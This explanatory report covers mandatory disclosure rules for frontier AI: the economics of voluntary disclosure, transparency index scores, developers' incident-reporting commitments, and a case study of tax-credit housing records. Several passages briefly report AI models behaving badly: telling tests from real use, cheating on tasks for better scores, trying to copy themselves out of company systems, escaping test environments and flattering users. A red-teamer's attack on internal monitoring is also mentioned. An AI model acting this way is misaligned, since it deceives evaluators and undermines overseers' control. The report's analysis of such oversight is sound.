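# Mandatory disclosure for frontier AI: deployments, capabilities and incidents

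## What is a mandatory disclosure regime, and what does it mean for frontier AI?

A mandatory disclosure regime is a set of laws that requires companies to report specified facts to a regulator or the public, in a set form and by a set time. Such laws require nutrition labels on food and published accounts from listed companies. The idea is that people will act on the facts, for instance by buying a different product or writing a stricter rule, and that companies will change their behaviour in response. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, date the approach in the United States to at least the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. They write that governments turn to it where rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical.

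Freedom-of-information laws open records that a government already holds, whereas a disclosure rule makes an organisation collect and standardise facts, some of which it may never have gathered before. The same three scholars make this distinction in *An Unlikely Policy Innovation*, a chapter of their book *Full Disclosure*. They counted 133 disclosure rules that US federal agencies issued between 1996 and 2005, on subjects as varied as trans fats, vehicle rollovers and the tax on mutual funds.

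Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have recently begun to apply mandatory disclosure to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI.

### The six parts of a regime

In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2002) list five features shared by disclosure systems for health and safety risks. Disclosure is compulsory, the information comes in a standard form, the reports name individual companies, they arrive at regular intervals, and their main purpose is to reduce risk. Accidents happen at irregular times, so the requirement for regular intervals has to be loosened in a regime that covers them. A legislator has six practical questions to settle, and US company accounts are an example of how they can be settled.

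| Part of the regime | US company accounts | Choices for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies with publicly traded shares | Every AI company, or only the largest developers |
| About what unit | The company and, since the mergers of the 1960s, its product lines | The company, the model, or each use of a model |
| Which facts | Finances, under uniform accounting standards | Test results, uses, safeguards, failures |
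| When | Every quarter and every year | Before release, on a schedule, or after an event |
| To whom | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which makes the filings public | A regulator in confidence, the public, or both |
| What happens if they do not | The SEC can investigate and go to court | Fines, court orders, or nothing |

The unit of reporting can determine whether disclosure is useful. Between 1962 and 1969, as Fung and colleagues recount, mergers absorbed 22 per cent of the Fortune 500. Investors who had once seen each business's profits in its own accounts now saw a single total for the conglomerate, which could conceal a weak product line. The SEC responded by requiring companies to report data by product line. An AI company's general statement about its safety practices can similarly conceal a badly supervised use of a model. The remedy is project-level disclosure, which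 means reporting the same facts for each project so that outsiders can compare them.

A disclosure law can also go wrong in which facts it requires. Until 1963, American companies did not have to reveal which accounting policies they followed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded, demanded "information, reports, or records" about the training of powerful models. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) noted in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that the order did not specify what the reports had to contain. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), a study of rules on AI training data, calls this kind of problem a specification gap, in which the law states a goal but requires facts that would not serve it. The study also describes an enforcement gap, which concerns the last row of the table.

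### Before release, at intervals, after an event

Some disclosures are required before a product reaches its users. In the United States, a new car on sale carries a label giving its fuel economy, and the version federal agencies adopted in 2011 also shows how the car compares with other vehicles. Buyers get this information while they can still decide not to buy. The equivalent for AI is a report on a model's tests and safeguards, due when the developer releases the model.

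Other disclosure duties recur on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has happened. American water suppliers must send their customers an annual report on contaminants in their tap water. An AI developer could report every quarter on how it uses its own models.

The remaining kind of disclosure is required after a particular event. For example, a drug manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected side effect has to report it to the Food and Drug Administration. The reporting trigger is the condition that starts such a duty and its deadline. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) cite as a model the agency's MedWatch system, which offers different reporting formats to different parties. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining compulsory reporting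 with two looser channels: voluntary reports, and reports by journalists, watchdogs and members of the public. CSET later proposed that compulsory AI reports include the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people affected and the circumstances.

A disclosure regime that relies on one kind of report timing will leave gaps. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that reports tied to a model's release can leave out work that produces no particular product, such as ongoing internal AI research. A quarterly report would cover that work but could reach a regulator weeks after a dangerous failure. A report triggered by a specific event is faster, but it can't reveal a risk that has not yet produced an event.

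### The terms as they apply to AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its day. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier AI as "particularly capable general-purpose AI", a definition that is hard to enforce. US state laws instead define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. This number is a stand-in for capability, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when the model's capabilities are still unknown. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model, and the state laws call it "large" if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million.

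Deployment means putting a model to use, whether by releasing it to customers or by running it inside the company that built it. The second case is called internal deployment, and its definition is disputed. Several earlier papers confined the term to systems available only within the developing organisation. Charnock and colleagues reject that definition because a model on sale to the public may also be doing sensitive work in-house. They count any model that performs what they call privileged tasks: AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models, and maintaining the infrastructure on which the company builds and runs its systems. Under the narrower definition, a model would drop out of the internal-deployment reports on the day it went on sale, even if the company spent the following months using it to help build its successor. Defining internal deployment more broadly,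 as a developer's use of its own model, often before any public release, avoids this problem.

A capability evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do, and how well, under stated conditions. One evaluation might measure how much of a software engineer's job a model can complete, and another might test whether it can break into a computer network. Results are hard to interpret without the conditions, because the same model may score very differently with more computing power or better tools.

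An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or acts outside its permitted limits. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An event can be both, as when a model escapes its test environment and someone stops it before it does damage. Sources differ on whether near misses count as incidents. Wei and Heim count them. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserves "AI incident" for actual harm and calls a potentially harmful event an "AI hazard". A law that required companies to report only "incidents" as the OECD defines them would therefore not cover the escaped model.

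### What a developer knows and outsiders do not

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the others do not. This gap is wide in frontier AI, starting with test results. A developer chooses which evaluations to run and which scores to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, adds that readers of an outside evaluation need to know how long the testers had access to the model and who paid them. Scores have also become harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go undetected before deployment.

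Uses inside the company are even harder to see. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding tool Codex to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. These statements show that internal deployment happens, but they leave out most of what Charnock and colleagues would want to know, such as whether the model works for minutes or for days without a person steering it, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

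Failures may also appear in a company's logs, its records of what its models did. A log may show a model cheating on a task to get a better score, or trying to copy itself out of the company's systems. Customers may complain when a product misbehaves, but outsiders may never hear of it when the same thing happens inside the developer. Charnock and colleagues describe a case in which an outsider could investigate because Anthropic gave him permission. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

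Developers publish some of this voluntarily, though they have commercial reasons to hold back. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores major developers out of 100 for openness, put the average at 40, down from 58 a year earlier. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the index changed its criteria and added companies in between. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritize openness.

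Developers do not know everything either. Once a model is in general use, knowledge of its harms is spread among users, victims and the businesses that build products on it, which is why Wei and Heim favour taking reports from many kinds of people. A duty on developers covers only what developers know, though for internal deployment that is nearly all the relevant information.

### Four audiences and what each could decide

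Disclosure has an effect only if somebody uses the information. Weil and colleagues describe a cycle in which people must notice and understand the information and change a decision because of it, which gives the company a reason to change too. It therefore helps to ask, for each fact a company must disclose, who would use it and for what decision.

A regulator could use disclosures to decide whether to ask for more tests. For example, Kolt and colleagues suggest that if a developer reported that a model had new hacking or biological abilities, a government's national security experts could propose further evaluations. Regulators have few staff, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that a clear view of each developer's conduct would let regulators target their enforcement better.

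Customers, including governments, need to decide what to buy and how far to trust it. A hospital choosing a model to work unattended on patient records would want to know whether the model had exceeded its permissions elsewhere.

Researchers have limited time and must decide what to test first. Prompts that defeat one language model's safeguards often work on others, so researchers can use a published account of a failure at one company to decide what to test at the next.

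Members of the public can decide whether to use a chatbot, but their larger decision is whether, as voters, they think the current rules are strict enough. Bommasani and colleagues note that a person can reduce their own risk by wearing a seat belt, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on a whole society. To judge the rules, voters need facts about what has gone wrong under them.

These audiences do not all need the same document. Kolt and colleagues would send details of training and development only to governments. Information on risks, harms and safeguards would also go to outside experts and to other developers that contribute their own reports. Publishing the configuration of a monitoring system would help attackers far more than voters.

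### Licensing, standards and liability

Disclosure is easy to confuse with licensing, safety standards and liability, which are stronger tools that often accompany it. Licensing makes a company obtain permission before it acts. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency examines toxicity studies before it registers a pesticide for sale. A safety standard specifies how something must be built or done, as California's building rules do when they cap the height of a stair at 7.5 inches. Liability makes whoever is legally responsible for a harm pay for it afterward. A pure disclosure rule does none of this, so a developer that reports truthfully and on time that its model broke out of a test environment has complied, even if it keeps running the model.

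In practice, governments layer these tools. *Designing Transparency Policies* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2009) gives the example of American workplaces. Massachusetts began in 1886 with safety standards and an agency to enforce them. Maryland added a compensation insurance scheme in 1902, and in later schemes employers with bad injury records paid higher premiums. Disclosure was added last. It can make the other tools work better, since a licensing body needs test results, an inspector needs to know which site to visit, and an injured person who sues needs a record of what the company knew. Bommasani and colleagues say bluntly that transparency alone does not remedy any harm, and that what companies disclose needs independent checking.

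Weil and colleagues advise using tools other than disclosure when no agreed measure exists, when nobody can explain the risk clearly, or when the agency in charge lacks the capacity to run the system. The lack of an agreed measure is a fair objection to disclosure for frontier AI, because Bengio and colleagues find that benchmark scores do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. This objection applies most to rules based on capability scores, and much less to rules that require companies to report plainer facts, such as whether a model is running inside the company, which systems it can reach, who reviews its work and whether it has got out of its test environment. A law can require companies to report these facts before anyone agrees on how to measure danger.

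## Why do developers not disclose enough on their own?

A disclosure law is unnecessary if companies have enough reason to publish the facts themselves. Economists have shown that they do under certain conditions, and those conditions are a good guide to which facts AI developers will volunteer or withhold.

### From lemons to unravelling

The economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* describes a used-car market in which sellers know whether a car is bad, a "lemon" in American slang, and buyers do not. Buyers will therefore pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars refuse that price and withdraw, so the average quality of the remaining cars falls, and the price falls with it. In the worst case, trade stops altogether, even though some buyers would have paid a fair price for a good car.

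Akerlof's sellers cannot prove that their cars are good. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers in 1981, worked out what happens when sellers can. Suppose a seller may stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers can check any claim or a court will punish a false one. The seller with the best product gains by revealing its quality. Buyers then know that the silent sellers are worse than they had assumed, and pay those sellers less. The best of the remaining sellers now gains by revealing its quality too. This continues until only the worst seller is silent, and buyers can infer its quality from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

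### Five firms

In a simple example, five firms sell products of quality 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. If a firm discloses its product's quality, buyers pay it exactly what the product is worth. They pay every silent firm the average quality of the silent group. A firm discloses if that earns it more than joining the silent group would.

Suppose first that disclosure is free. If all five firms stay silent, each receives the average, 50, so the firms at 75 and 100 disclose. The other three now receive their average, 25, so the firm at 50 discloses. The firms at 0 and 25 then receive 12.5 each, so the firm at 25 discloses. The firm at 0 receives nothing whether it discloses or not.

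Now suppose that disclosure costs 15, perhaps to pay outside testers. The firms at 75 and 100 still disclose, since they keep 60 and 85. The firm at 50 also discloses, because it keeps 35 and would get only 25 by staying silent. The firm at 25 stays silent alongside the firm at 0, because that gets it 12.5, while disclosing would leave it with 10.

If disclosure costs 40, the firm worth 100 discloses and keeps 60. The firm worth 75 would keep 35 if it disclosed, but it receives 37.5 if it stays silent, which is the average of the silent firms' values (0, 25, 50 and 75). It therefore stays silent, and so do the firms below it.

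| Cost of disclosing | Firms that disclose | Price of a silent firm's product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25, 50, 75 and 100 | 0 |
| 15 | 50, 75 and 100 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 100 | 37.5 |
| More than 50 | None | 50 |

When disclosure costs 40, buyers pay 37.5 both for a worthless product and for the second-best product, which is worth 75. They also can't treat silence as an admission of low quality, because a firm with a fairly good product stays silent too.

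### What else keeps firms quiet

In 1983, Robert Verrecchia analysed how companies decide what to disclose when disclosure is costly. He focused mainly on what a company loses when its rivals read the disclosure, which economists call a proprietary cost. When a manager stays silent, investors can't tell whether the news is bad or just not good enough to justify that cost.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that firms can stay silent even when disclosure is free, if buyers are unsure whether a firm has the information. Suppose there are ten firms, two at each quality level of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and one of each pair has tested its product. The tested firms at 50, 75 and 100 disclose their results. The tested firms at 0 and 25 stay silent. Buyers can't tell them from the five untested firms and pay all seven the group's average of about 39. A firm in such a market may prefer never to run a test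 that could go badly.

Unravelling also requires that buyers can verify and compare firms' claims. If every firm can call its product safe and nobody can check, a firm gains no advantage from making a truthful claim.

Finally, the argument works only if disclosing higher quality lets a firm charge a higher price. If "quality" in the example means safety for people other than the buyer, and buyers ignore it, the firm at 100 earns no more by disclosing than the firm at 0 would. Even the smallest disclosure cost is then enough to keep all five firms from disclosing.

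### Capabilities, deployments and incidents

Unravelling comes closest to working for the abilities that AI companies sell. Buyers want a model that writes good code, and developers compete to show that theirs does. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that almost all leading frontier developers publish results on capability benchmarks, while few publish results on responsible AI benchmarks. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 12 of 13 companies had published capability evaluations with their flagship model, but only four had published risk evaluations. Dye's problem arises here because an outsider can't know whether the other nine found something unwelcome or never looked.

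Even the published capability scores are hard to verify. Only two of the 13 companies released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model trained on the questions can score well without being more capable.

For deployments, proprietary costs matter most. A list of what a developer's best model does in-house would show rivals where the developer's research is heading. Dye's problem is smaller here, since everyone assumes that a company knows, or could find out, how it uses its own model. Third-party harm is a serious obstacle, though, because internal deployment has no outside customers who could reward a company for describing it by paying more.

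All of these obstacles apply to disclosing incidents. A company that reports no incidents may have had none, missed them or hidden them. Without a shared definition of an incident, the company with the most thorough monitoring will report the most and may look the most dangerous. The people harmed may not be customers, and a published account can help them sue. Rivals can learn from the account without publishing anything in return, which is why Kolt and colleagues would share reports only with developers that contribute their own.

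### What the Transparency Index measures

The index, from researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering what goes into a model, the model itself, and how people use it. The researchers contacted 23 companies for the latest edition, published in December 2025. Seven submitted reports, and the researchers compiled files on six more from public sources. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time, after which companies could contest their marks. The score measures only disclosure, so a company can earn a point by clearly describing a poor practice.

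IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. New criteria explain some of the fall, since only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, seven went down, with Meta falling from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, but the new indicators affect that comparison too. Changes in what individual companies disclosed are clearer evidence. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but in 2025 neither did. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford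 CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the centre that runs the project. The low level of disclosure is therefore well established, but the size of the decline is uncertain.

Companies scored lowest on the properties of their training data, meeting 15 per cent of the indicators on average. They met 25 per cent on usage data, 26 per cent on computing power and 29 per cent on the model's impact. They met 43 per cent on post-deployment monitoring, which includes how a company reports security and misuse incidents, but four companies scored zero there. The usage indicators concern products and customers, so even a perfect score on them would reveal little about internal deployment.

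The companies' own explanations fit Verrecchia's theory. Anthropic said the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that exact figures for computing power, combined with other facts about a model, could expose trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer the model. The researchers add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data.

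IBM met all 34 indicators on data, computing power and other inputs in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which shows that nothing in the technology itself prevents disclosure. The Index also uses this result to support the view that openness is mainly a matter of each company's priorities. That support is weaker than it looks, because IBM probably has less to lose from disclosure than OpenAI or Google. IBM put the whole cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, a small sum for frontier AI, and its methods are probably worth less to competitors than theirs.

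Bommasani and colleagues also found "systemic opacity in key areas" and no settled industry norms for transparency. Rishi Bommasani is a lead author of both that report and the index, so their findings are not independent.

### Would companies tell a government?

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, compiled evidence from public documents and a survey of companies on whether developers report serious incidents and warn governments. Penalties under the European Union's AI Act and California's new law had not yet begun, so the evidence mostly shows what companies promised voluntarily.

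The institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. It also found no commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI to notify a government when a model crosses a danger threshold. Anthropic had promised to notify a US government body if a model needed protection above the second level of the company's safety scale. Google DeepMind wrote that it would "aim to share relevant information" with authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This wording leaves the company to judge whether the risk is material and whether its own safeguards have dealt with it. Both commitments concern what a model can do, so a less capable model could break out of a test environment without triggering either.

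OpenAI's survey answer, as the institute quotes it, describes on-call staff, escalation thresholds and the ability to withdraw a model worldwide, but does not mention telling a government. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave the most specific answer: it reported having a 24-hour communication protocol and specific, named contacts at government agencies. Chinese rules already require AI providers to report unlawful generated content to the authorities, so Z.ai's answer is weak evidence of what a company would do without a legal duty.

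The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to June 3, 2026, still recommended that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. It found no such commitment from Mistral. Its reviewers also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally near a danger threshold. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise to notify authorities as easily as a pledge to pause.

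These findings are limited because a company may have a notification plan it has never published, and because the institute has to take official statements as true. Mistral, which came last in the 2026 ranking, objected that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is partly reasonable because Mistral lets users download and modify its models, but it does not explain why the company also did not answer the institute's survey.

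### Do reputation and customers already reward openness?

The case against a mandate is that the market already rewards openness and needs time more than law. Akerlof himself named brands and guarantees as ways for honest sellers to overcome the lemons problem. The three highest scorers in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* all sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build on it and can use technical detail. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy. Public rankings also seem to encourage disclosure, since companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators for the index's 2024 edition. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called it a win for transparency that five leading companies had answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly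 publish reports on people who misuse their models, and in 2026 OpenAI disclosed failures of its own.

However, much of this evidence concerns facts that customers want or that make the company look vigilant. Selling to businesses does not guarantee openness either, since Amazon does so and scored only 39. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46, and the index suggests that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one. Public pressure has not grown steadily. Still only five companies answered the institute's survey in the summer of 2026, and xAI had stopped taking part.

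Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents on 13 organisations and found a similar split. The public has more information than ever about how people use AI, but the prevalence of harms and serious incidents remains unknown. Companies voluntarily report some security incidents, which helps everyone detect threats faster, but they often overlook broader harms to users and society. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Companies can evidently share bad news when they expect something useful in return, but the public has no right to see what they exchange through the Forum.

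Concern for reputation pushes developers most strongly to disclose failures that people can already see. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively and published an explanation, but millions of people could have noticed that fault themselves. If a model misbehaves while doing research inside the company, no customer will notice, and the company's reputation suffers only if someone there reports it.

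## How does project-level disclosure work in affordable housing?

Developers of subsidised rental housing in the United States report on each project separately, and a developer that does not file the paperwork does not get the subsidy. The main federal subsidy for building such housing is the Low-Income Housing Tax Credit (LIHTC), which Congress created in 1986. *Housing Market Transparency Act*, a summary from Rep. Horsford's office of a bill on LIHTC data, reports that the credit has financed more than 3.6 million homes so far and cites a congressional estimate that it will cost over $14 billion in tax revenue in fiscal year 2026. The programme has produced decades of project-level records, and auditors and researchers have examined their quality closely.

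### How the credit works

Each year the federal government gives every state tax credits, mainly in proportion to its population. A state or local housing finance agency awards them to developers, who compete by submitting proposals. The winning developer usually sells a share in the project to an investor, such as a bank, which pays cash up front and claims the credits against its own taxes for ten years. The cash reduces the amount the developer has to borrow, so it can charge lower rents. In return for the credits, the owner must keep a minimum share of the homes affordable for at least 30 years. One option is to reserve 40 per cent of the homes for households with up to 60 per cent of the area's median income.

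The size of the credit depends on the project's cost, under a formula in *Instructions for Form 8609* (2022) from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. Suppose a new building has $10 million of eligible costs, which include construction and most fees but not land. If 80 of its 100 equally sized flats are for low-income tenants, 80 per cent of the cost counts, or $8 million. At a credit rate of 9 per cent, the investor can take up to $720,000 off its tax bill each year for ten years, or $7.2 million in total.

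Every additional $1 million of eligible costs in this example could bring in another $720,000 of credits, so the developer can gain by overstating them. Agencies are supposed to award no more than a project needs to be financially viable, which requires knowing what the project actually cost.

### One project's paper trail

The most thorough study of these records is *Low-Income Housing Tax Credit* (2018) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. It explains that an agency must check a project's costs when the developer applies, when the agency commits the credits, and when the project is "placed in service", or ready for tenants. At this last stage, the developer submits a final cost certification listing the project's total and eligible costs. If the project has more than ten units, an independent accountant must audit the certification.

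The agency then fills in the first part of a separate Form 8609 for each building and gives the building an identification number. The building keeps that number if it receives credits again. The owner completes the form and files it once with the IRS, which also gets a copy from the agency. The owner then reports on compliance every year for 15 years, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 8609-A* (2025). If the owner breaks the rules in that period, the IRS can refuse the credits or take back credits that investors have already claimed.

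The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) gets its data separately. HUD began compiling a public database of LIHTC properties in the mid-1990s, at first through a contractor. The Housing and Economic Recovery Act of 2008 required housing finance agencies to send HUD tenant data, which they get from owners, at least once a year.

| Record | Who completes it | Who receives it | Main facts |
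|---|---|---|---|
| Final cost certification | Developer, with an accountant's audit | Housing finance agency | Total costs, eligible costs, sources of money |
| Form 8609 | Agency, then owner | IRS | Building number, date placed in service, yearly credit, costs that count toward it |
| Form 8609-A | Owner, for 15 years | IRS | Compliance with the rules, credit for the year |
| HUD property form | Agency | HUD, which publishes a database | Name, location, size, finances, other subsidies, intended tenants |
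| HUD tenant form | Agency, using owners' data | HUD, which publishes summary tables | Race, ethnicity, age, family composition, disability, income, rent, rental assistance |

No single body has all the information about a project. The housing finance agency has the cost data, but it sends the IRS only what the IRS needs to check a tax return. HUD has the tenant data but no right to see the cost data. Congress pays for the programme through lost tax revenue and has no national record of what the buildings cost. Tenants often cannot find out when the limits on their rent will end.

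### What 1,849 projects cost

GAO had to build its own database to find out what drives LIHTC costs. It collected records from 12 housing finance agencies, ten state and two city, that together controlled half of the credits available in 2015. The database covered 1,849 projects completed between 2011 and 2015. GAO's staff had to type in the figures for 1,356 of them from paper files or scans. Illinois, for example, supplied scanned paper, while Ohio had all its projects in one spreadsheet. The audit ran from May 2015 to September 2018.

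The median project cost $204,000 per home. For new buildings, the median ranged from about $126,000 in Texas to about $326,000 in California. Within California, the most expensive new project cost $606,000 more per home than the cheapest, while in Georgia the difference was $104,000.

GAO then used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding the other recorded ones constant. The largest effect it reported was for the size of the project. Compared with projects of fewer than 37 units, the cost per unit was lower by about:

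- $31,000 in projects of 37 to 50 units
- $56,000 in projects of 51 to 100 units
- $85,000 in projects of more than 100 units.

New construction cost about $39,000 more per unit than renovation. Urban units cost about $13,000 more than those elsewhere, and homes for older people cost about $7,000 less, perhaps because they are smaller.

Some of these results could help an agency cut its costs. The saving for the largest projects equals more than 40 per cent of the median cost of a home, so an agency that funds many small projects could consider whether it needs to. California's projects had an average of about six sources of money besides the credit, and each can add legal fees and delays. Washington state let developers apply for several public funds through one form, and had some of the lowest fees and other non-construction costs. Florida could see that its median developer's fee, $2.1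 million, was well above the next highest, $1.5 million in New York and Texas.

The estimates are limited because the 12 agencies do not represent the whole country and the size of each effect varied among them. GAO couldn't properly separate high-rise from low-rise buildings because agencies classified them differently, but it found that projects with at least one building of 60 or more units cost about $15,000 more per unit than those of more typical design. A state could therefore misread the result on project size as a reason to build high-rises.

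### How inconsistent records hid the reasons for costs

The agencies all collected cost data, but without common definitions. New York state sorted tenants into 39 types and Texas into two, so GAO could compare costs only for older people's housing, a category federal law defines. New York City combined contractors' fees with construction costs. Only four agencies had usable figures for a building's total floor area, and the records generally didn't include whether it was built of wood, brick, steel or concrete.

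These omissions prevented GAO from determining whether subsidised housing costs more than ordinary housing. The construction industry normally compares buildings by cost per square foot of total floor area. Industry groups also had no data on ordinary projects to share, so better LIHTC records would have solved only part of the problem.

Even a simple extra field can be valuable. The agencies in California, Florida and Texas recorded whether a project had a green-building certificate, which let GAO estimate that certified projects in those states cost about $19,000 more per unit. GAO could not make the same estimate for the other nine agencies.

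A different problem affected the fees of syndicators, the firms that pool investors' money and put it into LIHTC projects. Industry estimates put their main fee, which does not go into the building, at between 2 and 8 per cent of the money invested, or $152,000 to $608,000 on the median project in GAO's sample. IRS officials told GAO that the rules already required developers to report this fee, but none of the 12 agencies asked for it on the cost certification. Agency officials thought the rule covered only costs that the developer paid, and investors pay this fee. The National Council of State Housing Agencies, which represents the agencies, said it was surprised to learn how the IRS read the rule.

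The agencies had a reasonable case. The written rules did not clearly mention the investors' fee, a developer may not know how much it is, and the developer's accountant may have no access to the investment fund's books. A better rule would have required the syndicator, which knows the amount, to disclose the fee. Some syndicators already sent agencies letters stating it, so the information was available for individual projects.

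### Contractor costs and fraud

A developer's cost certification groups the work of many contractors into a few broad categories, which makes it hard to detect fraud in which a contractor inflates its bill and shares the excess with the developer. The developer's accounts can still match the inflated bill, so the agency may award credits for costs that nobody really incurred.

Federal prosecutors found such schemes in Florida. In one, developers and contractors inflated costs on numerous projects and obtained $36 million in excess tax credits and federal grants. Seven people pleaded guilty, and three went to prison. In another, involving four projects, a subcontractor paid $5.2 million in forfeiture and fines.

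As a remedy, GAO proposed making the main contractor certify its own costs, so that the agency could compare two sets of figures. Florida introduced this requirement after the fraud cases. Ohio also required it for all projects, while Arizona and Georgia required it only when the contractor had ties to the developer. In similar cases, California made auditors check costs down to the subcontractor level. Among the 45 agencies outside the sample, GAO found the requirement in the published plans of only four: Delaware, Kentucky, Michigan and Missouri.

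Two agencies estimated that contractor certification would add $5,000 to $15,000 to the cost of a project, at most about 0.2 per cent of the $7.6 million that investors put into the median project. The National Council of State Housing Agencies replied that fraud had been rare in the programme's 30 years. But the standard records make this kind of fraud difficult to see, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to how common it is, and GAO noted that nobody knows its true extent. The Council itself had begun to recommend additional checks in 2017.

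### Why the IRS rejected the recommendations

GAO made three recommendations to the IRS in 2018: require cost certifications from main contractors, encourage agencies to standardise their cost data, and tell them how to collect data on syndicators' fees. The IRS disagreed with all three. It doubted that contractor certifications would uncover or deter false figures. It said that it collects only the data it needs for tax administration, and that gathering more without authority from Congress would misuse its resources. It considered the existing rules on syndicators' fees sufficient.

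The IRS's strongest argument is that, as a tax authority, it needs to know whether an investor claimed the right credit, and it can check that without knowing why a building in Chicago costs more than one in Ohio. GAO partly accepted this and softened its second recommendation, which had asked in draft that the IRS help design a framework for collecting the data. The other two replies are less convincing, because several agencies already used contractor certifications and the reaction to the IRS's reading of the fee rule showed that the rule was unclear.

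GAO also suggested that Congress choose an agency to collect and analyse the cost data. The Council questioned whether national data would be worth the money and asked what anyone would learn by comparing Hawaii with Arkansas. It also feared that Congress would require the work without funding it. Congress had done this with the 2008 law on tenant data, authorising $6.1 million for HUD to carry it out but never appropriating the money. The Treasury does collect and publish detailed project data for another tax credit, the New Markets Tax Credit, so such reporting is possible for a subsidy delivered through the tax system.

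GAO still listed all three recommendations as open in August 2025, and Congress had not chosen an agency as of February 2025.

### What tenants cannot find out

Tenants need to know when the rent limits on their building will end. Federal law sets a minimum of 30 years for projects that received credits from 1990 onward, but many states require or reward longer periods. Some owners can also leave early through a procedure called a qualified contract. After 14 years, the owner can ask the housing finance agency to find a buyer who will keep the homes affordable, at a price set under the programme's rules. If the agency finds no buyer within a year, the limits end over the next three years. Other owners have given up this right, either because the state required it or to win credits.

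A tenant trying to work out a building's future would need to know when its restrictions end, whether the owner has waived the right to a qualified contract, and who owns the building now. *Improving Low-Income Housing Tax Credit Data for Preservation* (Aurand, McElwain and colleagues, 2022), a report from the National Low Income Housing Coalition and the Public and Affordable Housing Research Corporation, found that HUD's database did not reliably supply any of these facts. HUD had agreed to collect the actual end dates but had not yet published them. The database had no field for waivers, and it generally listed the owner at the time the building opened. Owners often change after the tenth year, when investors have received their credits.

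The researchers checked the websites of 55 housing finance agencies and interviewed staff at 25. Of the 55, 93 per cent published something about individual properties, but only 18 per cent gave the date on which restrictions end and 7 per cent gave information on waivers. The interviews showed that agencies often had this information but did not publish it. Of the 25, 22 kept end dates but only two put them online, and 14 kept data on waivers but none put it online. Most of the agencies that kept the information offline said they would supply it on request.

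Some agencies had practical reasons for withholding the data. One had to look through paper agreements to find the waivers, and another wanted to check each end date before releasing it, because the dates are hard to calculate. Others feared that investors would use the data to find buildings they could buy and rent out at market prices. That risk is real, but secrecy probably hurts tenants more than it stops investors, because professional investors can request records and pay people to search them much more easily than tenants can.

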